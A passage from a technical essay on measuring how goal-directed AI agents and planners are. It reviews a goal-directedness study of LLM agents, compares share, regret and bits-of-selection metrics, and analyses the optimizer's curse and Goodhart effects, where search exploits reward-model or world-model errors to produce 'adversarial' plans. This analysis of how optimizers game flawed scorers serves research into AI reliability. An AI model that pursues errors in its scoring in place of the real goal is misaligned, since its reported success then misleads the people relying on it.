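The researchers estimated E[R_full] by averaging over 10,000 simulations. The other tasks need more skills, so they also tested how many arrangements an agent can think of, how accurately it evaluates them, how well it picks the best one, and how closely what it builds matches a requested arrangement.

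By the author's arithmetic, a tower of two blocks chosen at random from four averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest is only 2 cm taller, at 17 cm. Suppose the simulation gives 16.8 cm for an agent whose actual towers average 16.4 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.4/1.8, or 0.78. Its share would be only 1.4/2, or 0.70, if measured against the tallest possible tower.

The study covered eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. *GDM paper*, a forum comment on the study, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. It concludes that the test is mostly saturated, so it can't show whether later models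 are more goal-directed.

Much of the shortfall came from careless measuring. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then built suboptimal towers without taking any more.

The results also show that the share can differ widely from regret. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, so all of them had some regret, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness because they built about as well in the full task as in the separate building test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had lower goal-directedness because they were nearly perfect in the building test, which raised the denominator, but did no better than the others on the full task.

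These results depend on the separate tests bringing out an agent's full ability. If an agent is careless there too, the estimate of R_full is too low and the agent looks more goal-directed than it is. Everitt and colleagues also left out runs that an agent didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps, which may overstate the scores of the smaller models, since they had the most unfinished runs. Conversation length is less likely to explain the shortfall, because Gemini models generally did better when led through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation than they did on the full task. Developers may also have trained their models to be brief, in which case an agent that takes few readings is balancing brevity against the task rather than failing to pursue its goal.

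### Three denominators for a planner

A planner's main capability is its world model, and using the model fully means finding the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The Blocksworld simulation similarly chooses blocks by their estimated heights, which correspond to predicted cost, and scores the choice by the true heights. The closest equivalent of R_full is therefore the real result of the plan that an exhaustive search over predicted cost would select.

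What a planner could have attained can be defined by the best plan possible in the world, the best plan according to the learned model, or the best plan among the candidates the planner tried. Dividing the planner's real gain over the baseline by the real gain of each of these plans gives a world share, a model share and a pool share, respectively.

Suppose a robot arm has to push a cube 10 cm to a target. Random plans always miss the cube, so they leave it 10 cm from the target. The planner tries many plans, including A and B below, and executes A because A has the lowest predicted cost of all the plans tried. The distances are in centimetres.

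| Plan | Tried? | Predicted distance from target | Actual distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the executed plan | Yes | 1 | 6.4 |
| B, the best plan tried | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| C, the plan with the lowest predicted cost | No | 0.5 | 6 |
| D, the best possible plan | No | 4 | 0 |

Plan A brings the cube 3.6 cm closer to the target:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World share | 3.6/10 | 0.36 |
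| Model share | 3.6/4 | 0.90 |
| Pool share | 3.6/8 | 0.45 |

The planner got 90% of what a perfect search of its model would have achieved, but only 36% of what was physically possible. The world share is the product of the model share and the share that plan C would have obtained in the world:

0.36 = 0.90 × 0.40

The factor of 0.90 reflects search error, because the planner missed plan C, and the factor of 0.40 reflects scoring error, because the predicted cost ranks C above D. An engineer with these numbers should improve the model first, because a perfect search would raise the world share only from 0.36 to 0.40.

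The pool share divides the loss differently. Plan B would have obtained 80% of the possible gain, so 0.36 = 0.45 × 0.80. The 0.45 reflects a scoring error among the plans tried, and the 0.80 reflects the planner's failure to try anything better than B. A narrower search can therefore raise the pool share. If the planner had never tried B, A might have been the best plan in the pool, in which case its pool share would have been 1 even though the cube ended up in the same place.

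Which share to use depends on what we want to know. To assess the risk that a deployed system pushes the world into rare states, we use the world share, because a planner with a bad model has less effect on the world. A high model share could still be a warning, since a planner that has one despite a bad model may become much more effective as soon as someone gives it a better model.

A useful plan can have a model share above 1 or below 0, a problem the original measure largely avoids. Everitt and colleagues take a score above 1 as a sign that they have misjudged the agent's capabilities. A planner can score above 1 without any misjudgement, because an incomplete search of a flawed cost function can find a better plan than a complete one. If plan C actually left the cube 9 cm from the target, plan A would have a model share of 3.6. If C pushed the cube away, to 12 cm from the target, the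 denominator would be negative and A would score −1.8, even though A is useful and C is harmful.

We can avoid this by using predicted cost in the numerator too. If the model correctly predicts that random plans leave the cube 10 cm away, plan A achieves (10 − 1)/(10 − 0.5), or 95%, of the available predicted gain. This predicted share cannot exceed 1, and it measures only the search because it excludes model error.

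None of the denominators is easy to obtain. Executing the candidates identifies the pool's best plan, and a simulator can provide a bound on what the world allows. For the model share, a much longer search usually replaces an exhaustive one. If the longer search also misses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, the share comes out too high. An agent's measured goal-directedness is likewise too high when the agent performs below its ability in the separate tests.

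### Judging an agent by its own map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this change of reference point with a real agent. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid with walls. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activations. They then worked out the best moves on both the true grid and the reconstructed one.

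On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Many moves that seem not to pursue the goal may therefore result from mistaken beliefs about the grid, although some of these matches must be accidental, because there are only four possible moves. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the reconstructed grid slightly less well than the true one (82.5% against about 87%). The probe classified only around 70% of cells correctly, and Arghal and colleagues suspect that reducing a blurred position to a single cell lost information. When they allowed for several candidate positions, the reconstructed grids fitted the moves better than the true grid did, but allowing more positions also makes a match easier.

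An engineer with an explicit world model can read the planner's predictions for any plan, so they don't need a probe. This makes the share easier to interpret for planners than for the language models it was designed for.

### Competence and the accuracy of the model

A high world share over enough goals also implies something about the model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and then acts. Goals can be sequences, such as reaching one state and then another, and the number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, any of which will do. The agent counts as competent up to depth n if, for every goal of at most that depth,

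Pr(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · Pr(an optimal agent succeeds)

1 − δ is a lower bound on the ratio of the agent's success probability to the highest attainable one. Because this ratio is measured from a baseline of zero, it can be high on an easy goal even for a policy that doesn't pursue the goal. If a random policy succeeds 80% of the time and an optimal one 90%, the random policy has a ratio of 0.89, while its goal-directedness on Everitt and colleagues' measure is 0.

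The theorem states that the behaviour of such an agent determines an approximate model of its environment. If an action leads from one state to another with probability p, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate p with an error of at most

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Depth matters more than reliability here, since raising δ to 0.5 at depth 101 loosens the bound only to 0.1.

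The proof gives the agent the goal of bringing about one of two results over a series of attempts at the action. Either the transition happens at most k times, or it happens more than k times, and the agent's first move commits it to one of them. A competent agent will tend to pick the likelier result, so the value of k at which its choice switches, divided by the number of attempts, is close to p. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random or see only part of their surroundings, provided δ is below one half. With δ at one half, an agent could choose between the two results by tossing a coin, and p could not be inferred from its choices.

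This result is about information and doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. Richens and colleagues also prove that long horizons are essential, because even perfect behaviour on goals about the next state gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

The theorem implies that a planner with a bad learned model can't achieve a high world share on all deep goals, though it could still achieve one on a single benchmark. For example, it could do well on PushT with a model that is wrong about everything except pushing the block. The theorem also assumes a finite environment in which every state is reachable from every other. This assumption can fail in robotics, where an arm that knocks a cup off the table usually can't put it back.

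The guarantee depends on the agent's performance on its worst goal, which is a severe requirement. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, every agent that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. Their procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n. Good average performance may therefore be enough in practice, though the evidence comes from only one type of small, randomly generated environment.

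The competence bound also has a version that corresponds to the predicted share. If both success probabilities come from the agent's own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

### When nothing is attainable

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Some of their examples concern a mouse that may or may not be looking for cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. The same is true if a stone that can't move takes the mouse's place, or if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

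Rajcic and Søgaard criticize an earlier measure that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a goal than by assuming it acts at random. A mouse that chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero when the agent's actions can't affect the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed.

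They suggest that the measure from Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle such cases because it allows for limited capabilities. But if random behaviour does as well as anything the agent is capable of, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the ratio is undefined. Allowing for capabilities makes this more common, since a goal that is attainable in the world can be out of reach for a particular agent.

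Suppose the only door in the Wall task is bricked up, so that no plan can pass the success test. Every plan then has zero bits of selection, because a random plan does just as well, and zero regret, because even an oracle planner does no better. The same plan therefore seems unoptimized when measured in bits and perfectly optimized when measured by regret, while its share is undefined. If the world model predicts that the agent can walk through the bricks, the planner's predicted share may still be close to 1.

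Tasks that are almost impossible cause more trouble in practice, because they produce a share that looks meaningful. If the best plan gains only 1 mm over a random one, a measurement error of 1 mm in the planner's gain changes the share by 100 percentage points. Summing the gains over all episodes before dividing, as Zhang and Li do for normalised regret, largely solves this. An episode with no attainable gain then adds zero to both sums.

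The share also doesn't depend on how hard a task is. An optimal policy's world share is 1 for every size of target. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region of a small grid world from one square to four, their measure's score for an optimal policy fell as the task became easier, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of purpose. Bits of selection also fall as the target grows, since more random plans reach it.

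### Rescaling the value

Adding a constant to the value of every outcome, or multiplying all values by the same positive number, leaves the share unchanged, but other transformations change it. In the cube example, plan A has a world share of 0.36 if the cost is the distance from the target, 0.59 if it is the squared distance, and 0.20 if it is the distance's square root. The model share stays between 0.89 and 0.92 because plans A and C end so close together that the choice of cost has little effect.

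A success test is a more drastic transformation. If success means leaving the cube within 5 cm of the target, plan A fails and its world share drops to 0. Plan C fails as well, so the model share becomes undefined.

Rescaling can reverse a comparison of two planners over several episodes, even though it can't change which of two plans is better in a single episode. Suppose one planner leaves the cube 5 cm from the target in both of two episodes, while another leaves it on the target in one and 9 cm away in the other. The second planner has the higher world share when the share is computed from distance (0.55 against 0.50), but the first has the higher share when it is computed from squared distance (0.75 against about 0.60).

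## A calculation: the best of 9,000 random plans

A best-of-N planner, which is simpler than CEM, draws 9,000 independent plans and executes the one with the highest predicted value. The properties of the normal distribution are enough to calculate all three metrics for this planner. No short formula gives the result of a standard CEM search, because its 9,000 plans are not independent.

Suppose the real values V of random plans follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model predicts

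U = V + E

where the error E is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and is independent of V and of the errors on other plans. The oracle picks the plan with the highest real value from the same 9,000, and the baseline for the share is the average random plan, which is worth 0. The figures below are the author's own arithmetic, apart from those with a named source.

### When the predictions are perfect

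With s = 0, the planner and the oracle choose the same plan, so regret is 0 and the share is 1. The best of 9,000 standard normal draws averages 3.83. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that if values have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average gain is at most their standard deviation times √(2 · KL), where KL is the divergence in nats. That bound is 4.03 here, and 3.83 falls below it.

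There are three reasonable ways to count the bits:

| Count | Formula | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the pool size | log₂ N | 13.1 |
| Average bits of selection of the chosen plan | (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) / ln 2 | 14.0 |
| KL divergence from the base distribution | (ln N − (N−1)/N) / ln 2 | 11.7 |

The average is higher than 13.1 bits because the winner is sometimes much rarer than one plan in 9,000, and these lucky runs raise the average more than the unlucky ones lower it. The KL formula is exact here because the values are continuous and never tie. It gives the lowest figure mostly because a single random plan has a divergence of zero but averages 1.44 bits of selection.

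### When the predictions are wrong

Now let s = 1, so that the errors vary as much as the real values do. The correlation between predicted and real value is

ρ = 1/√(1 + s²) = 0.71

The chosen plan's real value follows in three steps:

1. Predicted values have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²) = 1.41, so the highest of 9,000 averages 3.83 × 1.41 = 5.4.
2. Plans with predicted value U have an average real value of U/(1 + s²), which is half of U here.
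3. The chosen plan is therefore worth 2.7 on average.

In general, the planner obtains 3.83ρ and the oracle 3.83.

| Error s | Correlation ρ | Predicted value | Real value | Regret | Share | Bits at that real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 | 100% | 13.9 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 71% | 8.2 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 12.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 32% | 3.1 |

The last column gives the bits for a plan with the average real value. Averaging the bits over many runs instead gives 14.0, 8.6 and 3.7. With s = 3, the chosen plan is worse than the average random plan in about one run in ten.

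The planner scores 14.0 bits on predicted value in every row because it always picks the plan with the highest predicted value. Its KL divergence over plans also stays at 11.7 bits. The KL divergence over real values falls to about 5.4 bits with s = 1 and 1.1 bits with s = 3, so most of the selection is for prediction error rather than real value.

### Why the bits fall faster than the share

The share equals the correlation ρ, whatever the size of the pool. The fraction of bits that survives is roughly ρ², because the bits of a plan grow with the square of its value. For a large value x, the fraction of random plans that do at least as well is approximately

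e^(−x²/2) / (x√(2π))

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm gives

bits ≈ x²/(2 ln 2) + log₂(x√(2π))

The planner's real value is ρ times the oracle's, so the first term shrinks by a factor of ρ². With s = 1, it halves from 10.6 bits to 5.3. The second term hardly changes, so the plan keeps 59% of the oracle's bits instead of 50%. The second term's share of the total shrinks only slowly as the pool grows, so for pools of realistic size ρ² underestimates the fraction of bits the plan keeps.

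### A pool four times as large

Quadrupling the pool to 36,000 plans raises the average best draw from 3.83 to 4.16. The changes are:

| | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits on predicted value | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Predicted value | +0.33 | +0.47 | +1.04 |
| Real value | +0.33 | +0.23 | +0.10 |
| Bits on real value | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Regret | 0 | +0.10 | +0.23 |
| Share | 0 | 0 | 0 |

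As the model gets worse, the larger search raises predicted value more and true value less. Only a fraction ρ² of any gain in predicted value is real, and that fraction is a tenth when s = 3.

Regret rises even though the plan gets better, because the oracle also searches the larger pool and its plan improves more. Measured against a fixed reference plan worth 5, regret with s = 1 would have fallen from 2.3 to 2.1. Anyone who reports that regret grew with search should therefore say whether the oracle's pool also grew.

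### The optimizer's curse

With s = 1, the model predicts 5.4 for a plan that is worth 2.7. Its prediction for a plan picked at random is right on average, so the overestimate comes entirely from choosing the highest prediction. Smith and Winkler studied this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which covers business and policy decisions where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

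The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces a simple example with three alternatives that are all worth zero. The estimates of their value are correct on average and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 9,000 equally good plans, the expected disappointment would be 3.8.

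Real differences between the alternatives reduce the disappointment, though less than the paper first reported. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) explains that a simulation error made the original disappointment figures too low. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the published 0.22, and the best alternative is chosen 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the best alternative is chosen 98% of the time.

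The usual remedy is a Bayesian analysis that pulls noisy estimates towards what is typical. Smith and Winkler and a similar article a year later both used a hierarchical version, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. In the normal example, this means dividing every prediction by 1 + s². With s = 1, the winning plan's prediction falls from 5.4 to 2.7, which is correct on average.

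The correction calibrates the prediction but doesn't change the planner's choice, since dividing every prediction by the same number preserves their order. It can improve the choice only if the model errs more on some plans than on others and the planner can identify those plans. For example, a prediction of 3 with an error of s = 3 shrinks to 0.3, while a prediction of 2 with s = 1 shrinks to 1.0, so the planner should choose the second plan.

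### A bound on regret

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, prove a bound that doesn't require the real values to be normal. If a planner chooses the best-looking of N candidates, its expected regret against the best candidate is at most

2s√(2 ln N)

They assume that the errors average zero, have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and are independent of the real values. The set of candidates must also be fixed independently of the errors. The errors may depend on one another.

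The model scores the chosen plan at least as high as the truly best one, so the real gap between them is at most the amount by which it overestimates the chosen plan plus any amount by which it underestimates the best one. Across N plans, the largest overestimate and the largest underestimate each average at most s√(2 ln N), and adding the two gives the bound.

For 9,000 plans and s = 1, the bound is 8.5, while the regret calculated above is 1.1. A planner that picked at random from the pool would have a regret of 3.8, so in the normal example the bound is uninformative once s exceeds 0.45. The bound can be halved under the same assumptions, because the errors don't influence which plan is truly best. The error on that plan therefore averages zero, which leaves only the chosen plan's overestimate. For s = 1, the halved bound is 4.3, which is still higher than the regret of picking at random.

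The bound is also loose for an accurate model. With s = 0.1, the halved bound is 0.43 and the actual regret is 0.02. Small errors can only reorder plans of nearly equal value, so regret in the normal example initially grows with s², whereas the bound grows with s. The bound's form is still useful because it shows that, under these assumptions, regret rises at most in proportion to the error and very slowly with the size of the pool.

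Jia and colleagues note that an error shared by all candidate plans doesn't affect which one the planner picks, so s should include only the part of the error that varies between them. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 3, and eight ninths of their variance comes from an offset that differs between episodes but is the same for every plan within an episode. If an engineer pools the plans from many episodes, the correlation between predicted and real value is 0.32. Within each episode it is 0.71, so the planner gets 71% of the attainable value, not the 32% you would predict from the pooled correlation. In one set of simulated robot tasks, Jia and colleagues found that about half of the squared error was shared in this way. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, base a measure of model quality on the part of the error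 that can change how candidates are ranked.

### Errors with heavy tails

The assumption about tails matters a lot, because a heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal one with the same standard deviation. In the table below, the standard deviation of the error stays at 1 and the correlation at 0.71, and only the shape of the error distribution changes. The Laplace distribution falls off exponentially, and the Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom falls off as a power law.

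| Error distribution | Predicted value | Real value | Regret | Share | Bits at that real value | Change in real value with four times the plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 71% | 8.2 | +0.23 |
| Laplace | 7.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 37% | 3.7 | 0 |
| Student-t | 17 | 0.29 | 3.5 | 8% | 1.4 | −0.11 |

With Student-t errors, a planner that drew two plans and took the one with the higher predicted value would get an average real value of 0.44, which is better than it gets by choosing from all 9,000.

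Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that these three patterns hold generally for best-of-N when the real values are bounded and the error is independent of them. As the pool grows, the real value of the chosen plan rises towards the maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and eventually falls back to the average of a random plan with power-law errors. Their formula for how fast it falls back gives the 0.29 in the table. The formula assumes bounded real values, but allowing for normal ones changes the result by about 2%.

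This happens because a very high prediction can come from a good plan, a large error or some of each. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post on the same problem, explains that a mixture is more likely when both are normally distributed. Fewer than 1% of normal draws that are at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five, so one extreme draw is less likely than two fairly large ones. With heavy tails, the reverse is true. If the error has the heavier tail, the extreme draw is almost always the error, and the high prediction carries hardly any information about the plan's real value.

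*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results for a planner that accepts any outcome whose predicted value exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of real value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average real value back to that of an unselected outcome. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and real value has no upper limit, the average real value grows without bound. "Catastrophic" may be too strong a word, as a commenter under the forum post objected, because the planner only does as well on average as it would have without optimizing.

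Kwa and colleagues also show that limiting the KL divergence does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose a planner picks a random plan 999 times out of 1,000, and otherwise picks a plan with a predicted value above 10,000. With Student-t errors, its average predicted value is above 10, although its divergence from the base distribution is only 0.03 bits. With normal errors, the same divergence can raise the average predicted value by at most about 0.3.

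Heavy tails also loosen any bound based on the largest error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers errors whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ), where θ = 2 for normal-like tails and a smaller θ means heavier tails. The largest of N such errors grows as (ln N)^(1/θ). Increasing the number of plans from 9,000 to 36,000 therefore raises this maximum by 7% for θ = 2 and by 33% for θ = ½.

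Most evidence on real tails comes from reward models, which score language models' answers. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues tested 13 on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were worse than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. World models may have different errors, but these results suggest that harmful tails are specific to certain models and tasks.

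Such a tail is hard to find in a small test. Gui and colleagues show that changing how good the top fraction δ of plans really is can alter the average result of best-of-N by at most

(highest real value − lowest real value) × (1 − (1 − δ)^N)

If the predictions are badly wrong only for the top-rated 0.01% of plans, this limit is 1% of the range for the best of 100 plans and 59% for the best of 9,000. An engineer who executes 100 random plans and finds a good correlation therefore learns little about the plan that a search of 9,000 will pick.

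### Errors that depend on the plan

The assumption that error is independent of real value is probably the least realistic. A plan that swings a robot arm into an unusual position is more likely to be bad, and its outcome is harder to predict because the training data contain few similar movements.

In that case even normal errors can make the planner worse than random. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors are normal and their spread is greatest for plans of a certain real value, the chosen plan's real value approaches that value as the pool of candidates grows. If the spread is greatest for the worst plans, the planner ends up choosing the worst plans. In one simulation with up to 512 candidates, the average real value dropped by 1.9 standard deviations from its peak and ended below that of a random candidate. An ordinary test might miss the problem, since the predictions in one of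 the failing cases had a rank accuracy of 83%.

Making a model more accurate on the best plans can also hurt. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* includes an example in which real values are standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for plans worth between −1 and 1, but is zero for all others. The best-looking of 9,000 plans is then worth about 0.5 on average. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 for every plan, it would be worth 1.7. The excellent plans lose because none of them gets a lucky overestimate, while thousands of mediocre plans compete for one. (The post suggests that the real value tends to 0 as selection gets stronger. It actually tends to 1, the top of the range with errors, but that is still far below what independent errors would allow.)

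### Search that steers towards the errors

CEM violates the last assumption, that the candidates are fixed independently of the errors, because it uses the predictions to decide where to sample next. To see the effect, let a plan be a point in 50-dimensional space, let its real value be its coordinate in one direction, and let the model's error be its coordinate in a perpendicular direction. If the base distribution is a standard Gaussian, this is the earlier example with s = 1, and the real value and error of the best of 9,000 random plans both average 2.7.

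CEM can go much further. It shifts its distribution along the diagonal between the two directions, because predicted value rises fastest there. If nothing limits the actions, it might travel 30 units, or about four standard deviations per number in the plan. The plan would have a real value of 21 and an error of 21. Compared with an oracle that travels 30 units in the right direction, the share is still 71%, but the regret is 8.8 instead of 1.1. Regret against the best of CEM's own late candidates would be small, because they all lie close to the same diagonal.

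Adaptive search also makes rare errors easier to find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-N can only return what the base distribution produces, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how common the exploit is and on the number of draws. If one random plan in a billion triggers a large overestimate, a search with 9,000 independent draws has about a 1 in 110,000 chance of including such a plan. CEM can reach these plans gradually if predicted value rises steadily towards the faulty region. If each round made them ten times more common, nine rounds would be enough to make them typical.

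The bound is hard to extend to adaptive search. Setting N to the number of plans the search could have tried would cover all the possibilities, but such worst-case bounds can be far too loose, as Zhang and colleagues argue for learning algorithms, because an adaptive procedure explores only a small part of the space. Jia and colleagues therefore treat their result as a prediction about CEM to be tested by experiment. On one simulated robot benchmark, the model typically underestimated the cost of the plan CEM rated best and overestimated the cost of a plan known to work.

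## Searching longer with DINO-WM and LeWM: lower predicted cost, worse plans

If CEM steers towards a model's errors, a longer search could return a worse plan. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested this on released models in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by executing CEM's plan after every round of the standard 30-round search. Every execution started from the same simulator state, and the agent did not replan, so each result reflects a single search.

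On Wall with DINO-WM, the plans solved 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds of search but only 39% after 30. In a 60-round search, the final plans solved 28%. Predicted cost kept falling, but the median real cost began to rise after round 11.

With LeWM, success also fell, but by less, from 68% at the best round to 64% at the last on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, with 200 problems in each task. These two drops are weak evidence on their own, because picking the best of 30 rounds in hindsight makes a small decline likely by chance. The 17-point drop on Wall is too large to explain this way. On all three tasks, the search reduced predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

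### Problems that the search solves and then loses

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but its execution fails. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are images optimized until a classifier mislabels them. To rate a whole planner, they count the problems that its plan solves after at least one round, and then the problems among these that its final plan fails:

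adversarial rate = (solved at some round, but failed at the end) / (solved at some round)

They measured this rate for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In the Reacher task, a simulated two-jointed arm must reach a target.

| Task | Planner and model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved at some round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
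| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
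| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The rate depends on the model as well as the task, since CEM loses 52% of its solved Wall problems with DINO-WM and 14% with JEPA-WM. It also depends on the planner, because MPPI does worse than CEM on Wall with both models. The rate is 8% or lower in six of the thirteen combinations, and zero with DINO-WM on PushT and PointMaze. Tian and colleagues conclude that the seven planners with higher rates need repair. The two groups are less distinct than that suggests, because 15 losses out of 104 (14%) and 15 out of 178 (8%) could easily come from planners of similar quality.

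Tian and colleagues could compare the failing final plan with an earlier successful one on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems. In every case, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. These failures are therefore scoring errors, since the search had already found a plan that worked.

The rate also includes some noise, because a problem counts as solved if the plan from any one round succeeds. A plan close to the success threshold will probably succeed in at least one of 30 rounds and may fail in the last one by chance. On Cube, CEM's final plans fail on 25 problems that an earlier plan solved, but they solve only about eight fewer problems than the plans from the best round. Plans from different rounds solve different problems, so only part of the 16% reflects an overall decline.

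### What the search exploits

To see why the plans on Wall got worse, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from the same round and compared their predicted and real costs. At round 10, on average, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their real costs. At round 20, only 44% did, and the rest was prediction error.

In the normal example of the previous section, the fraction that carries over is 1/(1 + s²), where s is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the real values. Solving for s gives about 0.4 when the fraction is 85% and about 1.1 when it is 44%. s can rise even if the errors don't grow. By round 20 the candidates resemble one another, so their real costs may differ less while the errors still vary.

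This makes the optimizer's curse stronger, but it doesn't quite explain why real cost rises. As long as a positive fraction carries over, choosing a plan with lower predicted cost should still lower real cost a little, and in the normal example a larger pool never makes the chosen plan worse. But 44% is an average, so the relation may be reversed on some problems. It may also be reversed among the candidates with the lowest predicted cost, which are the ones CEM keeps.

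The errors on Wall come from a mismatch in the released training data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one unit in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent's position. The planner therefore chooses actions that are too large. The model's validation loss looked normal, presumably because the validation data contain the same mismatch.

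When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on positions corrected with the simulator, CEM's success rose from 39% to 82% and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. On a set of 50 problems, success was 84% after fine-tuning on corrected labels but only 42% after fine-tuning on the original ones, so the improvement came from the correction rather than the extra training. The sharpest decline in the study, on Wall, therefore comes largely from a data error and isn't good evidence of how long searches usually behave. That error doesn't explain the losses on Cube and Reacher, where LeWM learns from images.

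Better prediction does not always help. When Tian and colleagues recalculated the TwoRoom model's normalization statistics, its validation loss fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

It is hard to decide when a planner should stop searching, because the model's predictions give little sign that a plan is adversarial. Tian and colleagues tested several warning signs by measuring how often each ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one. Random guessing would score 50%. Predicted cost scored 51% on Wall and 55% on Cube, and the best measure of how unusual the predicted states were scored 56% and 63%. Limiting actions to the range of the training data lowered the adversarial rate on Wall to 37% but left it at 16% on Cube, where only 3% of the actions were outside that range. The model's predictions can also be wrong when each action is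 ordinary but the combination is unusual.

Gradient search shows a similar divergence. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, studied H-JEPA, a world model with three levels in which the upper levels set subgoals for the lower ones. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze called AntMaze. From 720 saved states, they executed the plans after different numbers of gradient steps and measured the squared latent distance to the current subgoal:

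| Gradient steps | Real error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 22.8 |
| 90 | 23.4 |

The gap between real and predicted error grew from 8.6 to 16.7. Nearly all of the real improvement came in the first 10 steps, and the next 80 mainly lowered the predicted error. The plans got only slightly worse after step 30, so this is better evidence that long searches are wasteful than that they are harmful.

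The model could still distinguish better plans from worse ones in general. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation between predicted and real error of 0.41 for recorded action sequences, but only −0.03 for the results of eight separate gradient searches from the same state. The searches had already removed most of the differences in predicted error, and the differences that remained did not indicate which plan was best.

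### The round-trip check

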